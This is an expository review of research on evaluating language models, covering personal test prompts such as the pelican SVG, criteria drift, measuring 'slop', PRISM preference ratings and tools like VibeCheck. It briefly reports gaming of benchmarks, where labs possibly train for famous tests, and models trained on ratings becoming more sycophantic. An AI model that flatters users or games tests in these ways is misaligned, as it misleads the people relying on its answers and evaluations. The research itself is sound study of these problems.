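Six graduate students checked a sample of the LLM judges' decisions. On the original prompts, the students agreed with each other 94% of the time and with the LLM judges 89% of the time, with kappas of about 0.8, although the researchers had excluded comparisons on which the LLM judges disagreed too much. On the personalised prompts, agreement fell to 40% among the students and 50% with the LLM judges, and both kappas were slightly below zero. The sample included only eight personalised comparisons, and the students said the long answers had made them skim. Itzhak and colleagues treat the personalised results as inconclusive.

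The students judged different pairs of models, so no human checked the comparison in the table. Its figures are LLM judges' predictions of what a beginner would like. A profile based on a real beginner's Reddit posts produced a similar jump, from 0.04 to 0.68 on 25 problems, but LLMs judged that test too. The experiment is good evidence that the prompt can change which model seems better, but it doesn't show which model a real student should use.

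### A pelican on a bicycle

About 39% of the survey's respondents keep a small set of personal test prompts, and 18% have a single "golden prompt" that they always use. The best-known example is Simon Willison's "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle", which he gave to 16 models in October 2024 (Willison, *Pelicans on a bicycle*, 2024). SVG is a format that describes a picture in code, as lines, circles and curves, so a model that only writes text can produce one. Willison chose this subject because he likes pelicans and thought it unlikely that the models had seen such a file in training.

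Anyone can judge the drawings in Willison's test by checking whether the bicycle's frame meets its wheels and whether the pelican's feet reach the pedals. One of the early drawings was little more than two circles joined by a triangle. According to AI Engineer's *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, a page about one of his talks, Willison had counted 30 significant releases in six months and found benchmark scores and leaderboards less and less satisfying. Giving every release the same odd task let him and his readers see changes that a score would not have shown.

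A year after the first test, Willison's *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025) still called the best attempts "laughably awful", and few models could draw a correctly shaped bicycle. By October 2026, Willison's *pelican-riding-a-bicycle* (2026) was praising both the bird and the bicycle from GPT-6.1 Terra and calling all three of Gemini 4 Argon's pelicans excellent. His complaints were now minor, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro putting both of the pelican's legs on the same side of the frame. The following month, Playcode's *MacBook SVG Benchmark* (2026) used the pelican only as a control that every model passes, and ranked models by how well they drew a laptop.

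A test on which most models do well can't distinguish between them, even if no developer trained for it. Once a test is famous, developers may also train for it, which is the worry behind Goodhart's law. Willison replied that he would catch them by asking for other creatures on other vehicles and seeing whether the quality dropped.

In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (dylancastillo.co, July 2026), Dylan Castillo tested whether AI models are unusually good at drawing the famous pelican on a bicycle. Seven models drew eight animals on six vehicles, three times each, and an LLM judge rated the 1,008 pictures. Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle 42nd of the 48 combinations. Some combinations are harder to draw than others, so Castillo also accounted for difficulty and for the quality of each model's other drawings, and found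 no developer whose model clearly did better than expected on the pelican on a bicycle.

All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, as did 81% of all the animals on bicycles and 78% of all the pelicans. The shared direction therefore may not be a sign of a memorised picture.

Castillo's test could have missed a small advantage, because the margins of error averaged about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. It also can't detect whether a developer has trained its model to draw all kinds of SVGs better. Willison says that Google is the only company whose staff he knows to have worked on SVG specifically, and that it has boasted about its pelicans. Such training does improve a model's drawing, so it isn't cheating, but it makes the pelican a poorer guide to how the model will handle other work. The pelican test seems to have lost most of its value because models learned to draw, and there is little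 evidence that anyone trained for that exact picture.

If a tester keeps a prompt secret, developers can't deliberately train a model on it, but nobody else can check the result. About half of the survey's respondents refused to let the researchers publish their prompts. Some may have wanted to protect a good test, though privacy is an equally likely reason.

### Criteria that change during grading

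Someone with a favourite prompt still has to decide what counts as a good answer. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who build products on language models try to decide this for one model's outputs. The model was told to pick up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence, without treating hashtags as names.

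The participants used a tool called EvalGen. It suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and writes several automatic checks for each criterion, some in ordinary code and some as instructions to an LLM judge. Meanwhile the user marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those grades. It calculates the match from two figures. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the checks fail, and the false failure rate, F, is the share of good outputs that they also fail:

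alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − F) ÷ (coverage + 1 − F)

In a separate trial, the researchers graded 100 product descriptions and found 49 of them bad. When a person chose the criteria, four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions but also failed 39% of the good ones, for an alignment of 66%. A fully automatic system needed nine checks to catch 49% of the bad descriptions, and it failed the same share of good ones. On a medical task, both systems caught only a third of the bad outputs.

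The more important finding was that grading the outputs changed the criteria people needed in order to grade them. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and saw it in five of the nine participants. Some wanted to add a criterion when they met a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two people at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided that it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

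Other criteria were less clear than they had seemed. Everyone wanted to keep hashtags out of the answers, but one participant meant that if a tweet said "#Nike", the model should leave Nike out altogether, while another was happy to see Nike as long as the hash symbol was gone. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and so suited only the second person. More grading could not have fixed this, because none of the checks EvalGen had generated for the criterion matched what the first person meant.

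Criteria drift makes it hard to treat human grades as fixed, since an output that someone fails in the first five minutes might have passed half an hour later. Shankar and colleagues recommend letting people revise criteria and grades together, as teachers do when they adjust a marking scheme partway through a pile of essays. They doubt that the criteria would settle with more time. The study can't confirm this, since the nine volunteers had at most 40 minutes and most worked on a task someone else had chosen.

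Later studies find similar behaviour elsewhere. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how practitioners evaluate their own products, reports that some use vibe checks to work out what to measure formally. One participant scored outputs systematically but still said that "it's based on vibes". In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators graded answers over several rounds and continued to disagree after the researchers simplified the task. Even when they gave the same score, they explained it differently. They also tended to merge separate criteria into a few overall judgements, and they liked longer answers with more references even when the quality was doubtful.

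*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that participants were more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability once they had seen outputs, while some of their earlier concerns became less common. This drift may mean that they had learned what mattered, or that the examples had narrowed their attention. The paper warns that language models asked to write criteria after seeing flawed outputs risk the same narrowing.

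In the proper-noun case, the original rule may have been too strict, or the graders may have got used to the model's mistakes. One way to find out would be to apply the revised rule to another model's outputs and ask someone who uses the results whether the relaxed standard causes problems.

### Breaking "slop" into parts

Criteria drift makes it hard for people to write down their own standards. It is harder still for researchers to define a complaint that is widely used but undefined, such as "slop", a word for AI writing that seems generic or worthless. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, linguistics, philosophy and language technology to define the word. Only 11 had come across it in connection with AI. Nine of the definitions mentioned irrelevance, seven mentioned factual errors and seven mentioned repetition.

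The researchers sorted the answers into a taxonomy and tried it out with five professional copy-editors, who discussed how to apply the labels. In the main study, three of them annotated news articles and short answers to search questions. Some of the articles were written by people, some by AI models, and some by AI models instructed to sound human. For each text, an editor first said whether it was slop, then highlighted the faulty passages and labelled the faults.

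The table gives the editors' agreement on each fault as kappa and as Gwet's AC1, a similar measure that is less sensitive to how often they use a label.

| Fault | What it covers | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Too little substance for the length | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Relevance | Material that is beside the point | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Factuality | False or invented claims | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Bias | A slant, or the lack of a viewpoint the text needs | 0.15 | 0.73 |
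| Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Coherence | Poor organisation | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Tone | Unsuitable, wordy or unnatural language | 0.01 | 0.24 |

Shaib and colleagues prefer AC1 here and consider density, factuality, bias and coherence dependable. None of the seven faults has a high enough kappa to pass the lenient threshold of 0.2 that Dunlap and colleagues use for vibes. Tone, the fault closest to what people usually mean by a vibe, shows low agreement on both measures.

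The editors agreed more on which passages had problems. Depending on the pair, between 64% and 80% of the passages one editor highlighted overlapped with the other's. All three marked a passage that repeats a point about a "secret code" near the sell-by date. These percentages don't correct for chance, though, and editors who highlight a lot of text will often overlap.

The three professional editors agreed least on whether a text was slop overall. They had the same guide and several rounds of discussion, but still didn't share a threshold for the label. Their kappas were −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, about what guessing would produce. Shaib and colleagues say the scores look poor partly because the editors seldom used the label, but the editors applied it to 36% of the articles on average, and AC1 reached only 0.21 at best.

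The verdicts were somewhat related to the taxonomy, since texts with more highlighted faults were more likely to get the label (correlation 0.63). In news articles, the best predictors included irrelevance, thin content and poor tone. In short answers, they were factual errors and bad structure, which makes sense because people looking up a fact mainly need it to be right.

The faults may not have caused the verdicts. The editors gave their verdicts before they marked any faults, so someone who had just called a text slop may have looked harder for problems. The students who disliked a cold teacher and then found his accent irritating made a similar mistake. Researchers could test this by having one group judge the texts and another mark the faults.

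Shaib and colleagues also gave the full guide to three language models, including GPT-5. The models called between 3% and 8% of the texts slop, compared with about a third for the editors, and agreed with the editors no better than chance. The editors agreed with each other no better than that, so the low agreement is limited evidence of a fault in the models.

Simple statistics did slightly better. Given one text labelled slop and one not, a formula based only on sentence structure, such as how deeply clauses nest, would pick out the slop about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Formulas based on vocabulary or on existing measures of the faults in the taxonomy did worse. Shaib and colleagues suggest that readers may react to patterns of syntax they can't consciously identify. If so, people couldn't list everything that bothers them about AI prose. But 68% is a modest score,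 and the formula was fitted to verdicts on which the editors disagreed.

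## Comparing what people say they want with what they rate highly

If readers respond to features of an answer that they never mention, their ratings should show it. Checking this requires data on both what people said they wanted and how the same people rated real answers. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains both for people born in 75 countries.

In the survey, 1,500 participants used sliders to show how important it was to them that an AI model be factual, safe, creative and so on. Most then held about six conversations each, some on any subject they chose and others about their values or a local controversy. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which was recorded as a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. After each conversation,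 they rated their favourite opening answer on most of the qualities from the survey and said how much each quality had influenced their choice.

The sliders don't distinguish participants very well. Helpfulness averaged 90 out of 100 and factuality 89, so nearly everyone wants both. Participants disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their values, and that slider averaged 54. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the sliders and the reasons people later gave for their choices.

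### What raised the ratings

Comparing ratings across people or topics can mislead. One person scores most answers around 80 and another around 45. Someone who asks for a recipe may be pleased with a tidy list, while someone who asks about abortion may get a refusal. Lists could then seem to raise ratings when the difference comes from the topic. These problems largely disappear when one person rates four answers to the same message.

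Chen and colleagues used this design on 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 of the participants. Their model of a rating is:

rating = level for that conversation + sum of (weight × feature) + effect of the model + effect of screen position + remainder

The first term accounts for generous raters and easy topics. The model's effect matters because a better model may also happen to write longer answers. The weights show how many points a rating rose or fell when a feature increased by one standard deviation, a typical difference between answers to the same message.

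| Feature | Related quality in the survey | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the user's message | Helpfulness and relevance | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Few cut-off or repetitive passages | Good writing | +1.58 |
| Words of caution | Safety | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | None | −2.14 |

Length, which had no slider in the survey, had the strongest association with ratings. The model that wrote an answer and the answer's position on the screen together explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding text measures of the seven surveyed qualities raised this to 22.6%, while adding five features missing from the survey instead raised it to 23.1%. Adding both sets raised it to 25.6%, leaving about three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

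These are associations, and longer answers usually contain more, so length itself may not explain the higher ratings. Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep to 50 words, and the median answer had 57. A "longer" answer might have 80 words instead of 40, which leaves room for a useful example. The result may not hold for the much longer answers that people now get. The ratings date from late 2023 and cover models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. About 13% of the answers stopped in mid-sentence because they hit a length cap, which could also make short answers look bad.

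Participants also tended to rate longer answers as more factual and informative, and answers with lists as more helpful and creative. The links were weak, with standardised associations below 0.1. Some of these perceptions may have been right, since a longer answer can hold more facts. Others could be halo effects, as when students disliked the accent of a teacher who acted coldly. Nobody checked the facts, so we can't tell from the ratings which perceptions were right.

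### Priorities, perceptions and plain requests

Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who cared more about a quality also rewarded it more. The answer depended on how they measured the quality.

They first used simple text measures, counting numbers and capitalised words for factuality and phrases such as "be careful" for safety. When someone placed a quality one standard deviation higher among their priorities, the weight on its text measure rose by an average of 0.09 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the factuality measure had almost no relationship with how factual participants found an answer, and an answer full of wrong dates would score well on it.

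The researchers also scored each model by how other participants had perceived its answers. On this measure, a person who prioritises safety should favour models that other people found safe, and people did favour models that matched their priorities. When the researchers tested the measures together, the average increase in weight was 0.85 points for other people's perceptions and zero for the text measures. For a formula that combined all the text features to predict perceptions, it was 0.33.

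The match depended on pairing each priority with its own quality. With perceptions tested alone, the average effect was 0.93 points, but it fell to −0.06 when the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality, such as safety with creativity. So the sliders contain some information about what people reward, though the effect is under one point on a 100-point scale. Perceptions also had an advantage as a measure, because averaging over many people and answers removes noise that affects a count made on one short text.

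Plain requests were more informative about length. Participants wrote a few words of feedback after each conversation, and Chen and colleagues used a set of rules to find requests for shorter or longer answers. People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight. By this estimate, someone who asked for shorter answers every time would give length about six points less weight, roughly enough to cancel the average reward for it. The link was weaker but still clear with only requests from earlier conversations. People's relative priorities on the sliders added no detectable information about length.

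The rules found only about a fifth of the requests that a human coder would have, and roughly a quarter of their matches were wrong. Oddly, requests had no detectable link to the ratings in the conversations that prompted them. The evidence therefore supports a general tendency better than it supports conclusions from any single comment. Even so, a developer who wants to know how long answers should be would probably learn more by asking about length than about helpfulness.

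### Three explanations for the gap

Poor self-knowledge is one explanation for the gap between people's stated preferences and their ratings, as Nisbett and Wilson would have predicted. But the gap narrowed when the researchers measured qualities as people perceive them, which should not have happened if poor self-knowledge were the only cause. The large weight on length is not evidence of poor self-knowledge, because the survey had no question about length. Several participants used a box for other wishes to ask for answers that were "short", "concise" or even "blunt", but the published averages don't show whether those participants went on to rate long answers highly.

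Poor measurement explains more of the gap. Someone may know that they value accuracy and still show no preference for answers with more capital letters. The change from 0.00 to 0.85 supports this explanation, though Chen and colleagues warn that averaging may account for some of the improvement.

People's preferences also depend on context. The reward for length was 1.68 points greater in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones, and it rose with the length of the user's message. The penalty for refusals was smaller on controversial topics, perhaps because some people thought it reasonable for a model to stay out of an argument. Kirk and colleagues had also suggested that a person may sincerely care about safety but never ask about anything dangerous. That person would set the safety slider high, but their ratings would not reflect this concern.

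The evidence for poor measurement and for context is fairly good, but how well people know their own preferences remains largely untested. A better test would ask people beforehand how much they care about a concrete feature such as length, then vary only that feature in the answers they rate.

### Predicting one person's choices

People differed in how much they preferred longer answers. On a scale adjusted for how widely each person spread their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If those weights follow a bell curve, an assumption of the statistical model, about one person in eleven would generally prefer the shorter answer, other things being equal.

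Finding that person is much harder. When Chen and colleagues split each participant's conversations in half and estimated the weights separately, the two estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average. In simulations, about six conversations per participant produced a correlation this low even when the differences between people were real.

The researchers then predicted which of two answers a person would rate higher in a conversation held back for testing. A formula fitted to everyone's ratings was right 65.8% of the time.

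| Change to the general formula | Effect on accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Add the person's feedback from other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add the person's record of liking particular models | +0.13 |
| Add the person's sliders, combined with text features | −0.23 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Use a more flexible formula with no personal information | +1.11 |

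In 10,000 comparisons, the best personal information would correct about 13 predictions, and the more flexible formula would correct about 111. With so little history, fitting predictions to the individual mostly added noise. Personal information might still help an assistant that has hundreds of conversations to draw on.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, tested personalisation with 530 of the original participants, who returned in September 2025, almost two years after their first ratings. The researchers had used those ratings to train two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. One learned from everyone's ratings together. The other also learned a short code for each person, which the software placed before that person's messages. A third version received a written description of the person and in some cases ran on a larger Llama model. Participants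 talked to all three and to the original model without knowing which was which.

| Version | Share of first choices | Later rating compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's ratings plus a personal code | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Written description of the person | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Most of the benefit came from the shared ratings. The personal code added about 1.5 points out of 100, and the difference between the two trained versions was not clear when participants ranked the models instead of scoring them.

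Length again explains part of the result. The trained versions wrote longer first answers, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being someone's first choice by 1.57. The version with the written description wrote the shortest answers, which largely explains why it did poorly. The version with the personal code kept a significant advantage over the original after the researchers adjusted for length. They suggest the codes captured preferences people cannot put into words. That is possible, but a small model failing to act on a summary written by GPT-4o is weak evidence that no description would have worked. The researchers also say they hadn't optimised the prompts and that prompting probably works better with leading models.

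People's stated preferences had changed little. When shown the description of an ideal AI that they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although daily use of AI models in the group had risen from 5% to 32%. They may have agreed easily, since the choice blindness experiments found that people tend to endorse opinions presented to them as their own. When the researchers let them edit the description, 47% did, mostly making small changes.

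Those descriptions were a poor guide to individual choices. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each person's demographics, values and stated wishes, showed it the four conversations and asked it to rank them as that person would. It picked the person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Across all participants, its rankings broadly matched the real ones, although it swapped the top two models.

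Personal taste probably matters more in creative writing. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 60 readers about their reading habits and tastes, then had each choose between 100 pairs of passages about 150 words long. Three people read each set, and their choices agreed only slightly (average kappa 0.14). A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the remaining ten with about 76% accuracy, while the best predictions from survey answers and demographics were about 62% accurate.

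The 76% is probably too high to be taken as a clear advantage for watching people over asking them. The researchers saved the model at ten points during training and reported whichever version did best on the test pairs. If ten versions guessed independently at random on ten pairs, the best would average about 74%. The real boost would be smaller because successive versions of one model are not independent. A simpler method that used readers' own choices without this selection step scored about 62%, no better than the survey. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 61% whether it received a reader's survey answers or a profile based on 90 of their choices.

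The 61% from the survey may not reflect much knowledge of the reader either. Without information about any reader, o4-mini could predict the majority's choice about two-thirds of the time, so it may have relied partly on general taste. Chung and colleagues conclude that stated tastes have limited use for prediction. They suggest that their questions may have missed what mattered, that 60 readers may be too few, or that what people say may conflict with what they choose.

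Readers' tastes may also depend on their training. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) estimated how much weight individual readers gave to different features of creative texts, and the readers fell into two groups, one mostly general readers and the other mostly critics and experts. But the two kinds of reader came from different datasets, so differences in the texts or tasks might explain some of the split.

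### Whether ratings express preferences at all

All these comparisons treat a rating as evidence of a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should check this assumption first. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people, asked the same political question months apart, gave largely unrelated answers. He argued that they had no opinion and answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

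Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, measurement artefacts and genuine preferences. Constructed preferences, which Slovic described, are those people form only when asked. Measurement artefacts come from the task, for example when someone misunderstands the scale. Genuine preferences are real attitudes or tastes, though they may be weakly formed.

To tell them apart, they check whether answers are stable over time and across wordings. They also reverse the order of the options and check whether answers to related questions fit together. These tests can miss differences in how raters interpret a word. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting. Both would be consistent, but averaging their scores would mix two different qualities.

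PRISM allows a version of the first test, because some people happened to rate the same material more than once. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person, 136 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers examined 44 of these inconsistent cases with an identical message, answer and model. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because these counts cover only inconsistent cases, they don't imply that most ratings are meaningless.

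In the most striking case, someone wrote "Hello" and rated the model's offer to help 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called the greeting case a non-attitude, because a greeting offers no basis for an opinion, and the Kanye West case a constructed preference, because a neutral answer can seem either balanced or evasive. These labels depend heavily on what the researchers thought a person could reasonably have an opinion about. The inconsistent scores may have a simpler explanation, since PRISM participants usually rated several answers side by side. The same greeting might score 100 beside three broken replies and 50 beside three friendlier ones.

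The larger effect comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two prompts that meant the same thing, the ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request with different technical phrasing.

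Less consistent raters also tended to see less harm, with an average rating about 13 points below that of the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The choice of raters can therefore matter a great deal, but this result doesn't show which verdicts were right. Someone who gives nearly every prompt 95 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict raters may look reliable partly because of how they use the scale. Removing raters at random would probably reverse some close votes too. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering raters this way produces better reward models.

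Unstable choices can still carry a usable signal, as Ghafouri and colleagues partly accept. If someone picks answer A over answer B in 75% of contexts, they have a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably train on it. In the usual reward model formula, 75% corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 points between the two scores. Adding raters also helps. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of picking the better answer, a majority of five will pick it 68% of the time and a majority of 25 about 85% of the time.

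Averaging ratings removes errors only when they point in different directions. If a confident tone or a particular wording pushes most raters the same way, adding more raters makes the wrong result look more certain. The association between inconsistency and lower harm ratings suggests that errors may not always cancel, although this evidence is weaker if the association partly reflects how strict raters use the scale.

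*PRISM-X* provides the best evidence that noisy ratings are still useful. Even within a single sitting, the model people scored highest was also the one they ranked first only 69% of the time. Yet the models trained on the 2023 ratings, including the inconsistent ones that Ghafouri and colleagues criticise, beat the original model in blind comparisons about two years later. They also beat it in conversations about emotional wellbeing, a topic the first study had not set.

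Training made the models more specific, giving more concrete, tailored answers, but also more sycophantic. GPT-5.4, acting as an LLM judge, scored the trained models about half a point higher than the others on both traits, on a ten-point scale. With length and other traits held equal, an extra point of specificity was associated with a rating about 4.9 points higher, and an extra point of sycophancy with a rating about 2.3 points higher.

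## Software that names the qualities behind a preference

Chen and colleagues decided in advance which features of an answer to measure, such as its length and its words of caution. Their method could not have discovered that raters liked jokes, because jokes were not among those features. Since 2024, researchers have built software that reads pairs of answers and proposes the features as well as measuring them. Language models do most of the naming and much of the checking, so the labels can sound right but have little to do with why people preferred one answer.

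### How VibeCheck works

VibeCheck, a system from Dunlap and colleagues, compares two models' answers to the same prompts. GPT-4o reads a sample of 20 pairs of answers in batches of five. For each batch, it proposes five to ten axes along which the models differ and describes both ends of each axis. The software keeps the axes that come up most often.

Two cheaper models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B, then judge a new set of pairs. On a friendliness axis, for example, a judge gives a pair 1 if model A's answer is friendlier, −1 if model B's is, and 0 if there is no difference or the axis doesn't apply. The software averages the two judges' scores and rounds halves away from zero, so when one judge gives 0, the pair gets the other judge's score.

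Dunlap and colleagues want a vibe to be well-defined, differentiating and user-aligned. It is well-defined if the judges agree about it, which they measure with kappa. It is differentiating if one model consistently scores higher than the other, which they measure with separability, the average score over all the pairs:

separability = sum of the scores ÷ number of pairs

A separability of 1 or −1 means that one model is friendlier every time, and 0 means that neither is friendlier overall. A vibe is user-aligned if it helps to predict which answers people prefer. Here is an invented example with five pairs, scored for friendliness:

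| Pair | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Combined score | User preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | B |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | B |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | B |

The judges agree on four of the five pairs, which gives a kappa of about 0.69. Separability is (1 + 1 + 0 − 1 + 1) ÷ 5, or 0.4. Someone who always attributed the friendlier answer to model A would be right about pairs 1, 2 and 5, wrong about pair 4, and would have to guess at random on pair 3. But users chose the friendlier answer in only two of the four pairs that had one. Friendliness is therefore moderately useful for identifying which model wrote an answer, but useless for predicting which answer users preferred.

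VibeCheck drops an axis if the judges agree too little on it or if its separability is below 0.05. It then collects the pairs for which the remaining axes predict the wrong author, and a language model looks for new axes that separate the two outputs in each pair. After three to five rounds, new axes rarely improve the predictions.

Dunlap and colleagues' method has no step that removes axes that fail to predict preference. They assume that GPT-4o will propose axes that matter to users because the prompt requests useful ones, and they test this only at the end. A later system, *PReMISE* (2026), adds a filter that keeps a criterion only if the preferred answer scores higher on it often enough. This matters because a feature like length can distinguish the answers in many pairs even when users prefer the longer one only about half the time.

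### Recognising a model and predicting a vote

The main test used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Llama-3-70B ranked about level with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus there, although GPT-4 often did better on other measures. VibeCheck found that Llama used more bold type, examples and humour than the other two models, and commented less on ethics. Llama also wrote "I", "we" and "you" about three times as often. Visitors tended to vote for humour and formatting and against comments on ethics, which may help explain Llama's high rank.

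A formula using the ten best axes was right 80% of the time about which model had written an answer, but only 61% of the time about which answer the visitor preferred. Guessing would be right 50% of the time in both cases. The axes describe the two models' habits well, but they capture only a small part of what decides a vote. The rest probably includes correctness, which an axis such as formality doesn't measure, and inconsistency in the votes. A habit can also identify a model without mattering to anyone. Dunlap and colleagues give the example of frequent use of the letter "e".

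Qualities drawn from the models' actual answers were better than a generic list at identifying which model wrote an answer, but no better at predicting which answer voters preferred. The generic list, which GPT-4o also wrote, contained ten common differences between models. It identified the author 72% of the time and predicted preference 61% of the time. It also showed that preferences depend on the task. Humour and emotional language were associated with winning answers to writing prompts, but with losing answers in science, mathematics and coding, where logical rigour mattered most.

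VibeCheck predicted preference better in some other tests, but those results are harder to interpret. In one, GPT-4o and Llama-405B had both solved the same mathematics problems correctly, and LLM judges standing in for users preferred GPT-4o's solution 76% of the time. Using its axes, VibeCheck identified which model wrote each solution 97% of the time and predicted the preferred solution 73% of the time. Someone who could recognise GPT-4o's solutions that reliably, and always predicted that they would win, would be right about 74% of the time, provided that the recognition errors were unrelated to the preferences. Dunlap and colleagues report that solutions that over-explained tended to lose. That may well be true, but the axes could have predicted the winner just by revealing which model wrote each solution.

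The VibeCheck paper also compares the software's findings with those of people. In an earlier study, 200 people read answers by ChatGPT and by humans to the same questions, and their observations were summarized as ten differences. VibeCheck found eight of them, though some of the matches are loose. For example, the paper pairs ChatGPT's disclaimers about its advice with its refusal to answer questions outside its knowledge.

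VibeCheck missed two of the ten differences between ChatGPT and people. ChatGPT may invent facts, and it sticks to the literal question while people digress and pick up on hidden meanings. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o missed these differences because it has the same weaknesses. An invented fact is also hard to spot by reading alone, like the wrong year in the essay about Juan Soto. Of the ten differences, inventing facts affects actual quality the most.

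### Turning votes into written principles

VibeCheck looks for ways to tell two models apart. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) instead takes judgements that people have already made and looks for the short list of principles that best lets a language model reproduce them. This reverses constitutional AI, in which developers write the list, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge answers.

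The software shows a language model a pair of answers and tells it which one won, and the model suggests principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to every pair, either picking an answer or marking the principle as irrelevant. The software discards principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs or are wrong more often than right. It ranks the rest by the number of pairs they get right minus the number they get wrong.

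Suppose a principle applies to 40 pairs out of 100 and picks the winner in 28 of them. Its score is 28 correct minus 12 incorrect, or 16. A principle that applies to 12 pairs and picks the winner in 11 scores only 10. The ranking therefore favours broad tendencies over narrow rules that people follow almost without exception.

A language model given a constitution may still judge answers by its default preferences, which often resemble the raters' preferences. GPT-4o predicted the human judgements in the AlpacaEval dataset about as well without a constitution as with one. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every judgement, so that the answer people had rejected counted as the winner. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed judgements in a test set of 65 pairs. With a constitution extracted from 65 other pairs, it agreed with 66%. This is good evidence that the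 constitution's principles carried information about the judgements, because GPT-4o's default preferences tended to favour the opposite answers.

The researchers then used the method to look for biases. They generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out the suspicious ones and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. The table shows how often people preferred the answer that better fitted a description.

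| Description of the answer | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Overly lengthy | 57.1% | 57.7% |
| Has a numbered list | 62.3% | 71.6% |
| Puts neutrality before information | 40.8% | 58.0% |
| Overly general and vague | 26.8% | 26.1% |

The first row probably shows a modest preference for longer answers, though the language model's wording of the principle makes it look like a preference for padding. The model found "overly lengthy" applicable to about 97% of pairs, and it is unlikely that nearly every pair contained an answer that was too long. It was probably just picking the longer answer in each pair.

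Findeis and colleagues warn that different constitutions may explain the same choices equally well. They also extracted constitutions for two groups of PRISM participants from different regions. The first group seemed to want concise answers and the second more detail. They used only 30 pairs for the first group and 80 for the second, and held none back for testing, so these regional differences are hypotheses to check rather than findings.

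A list of principles also leaves out how to combine them. If one favours accuracy and another brevity, the list doesn't settle how to judge a long, accurate answer. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, applied the same principles in two ways, by giving the list to an LLM judge and by counting one vote per principle. The two methods chose the same answer only 73% of the time. The LLM judge matched people's choices more often (64.5% against 60.7%), perhaps because it filled gaps in the list with its own preferences.

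Better wording helped. When the researchers discarded weak principles early and rewrote mediocre ones using examples of where they had worked and failed, vote counting agreed with the LLM judge 78% of the time and was almost as accurate. But different models still applied the same principle differently. When two models both classed a principle as relevant to a pair, they picked the same answer about 72% of the time, compared with about 80% when one model repeated the task. A constitution therefore fully explains people's choices only in combination with the model that applies it.

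Some of the same researchers have turned the method into a public toolkit. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, measure how strongly votes favour a trait by multiplying two numbers:

strength = kappa between the trait and the votes × share of pairs in which the answers differ on the trait

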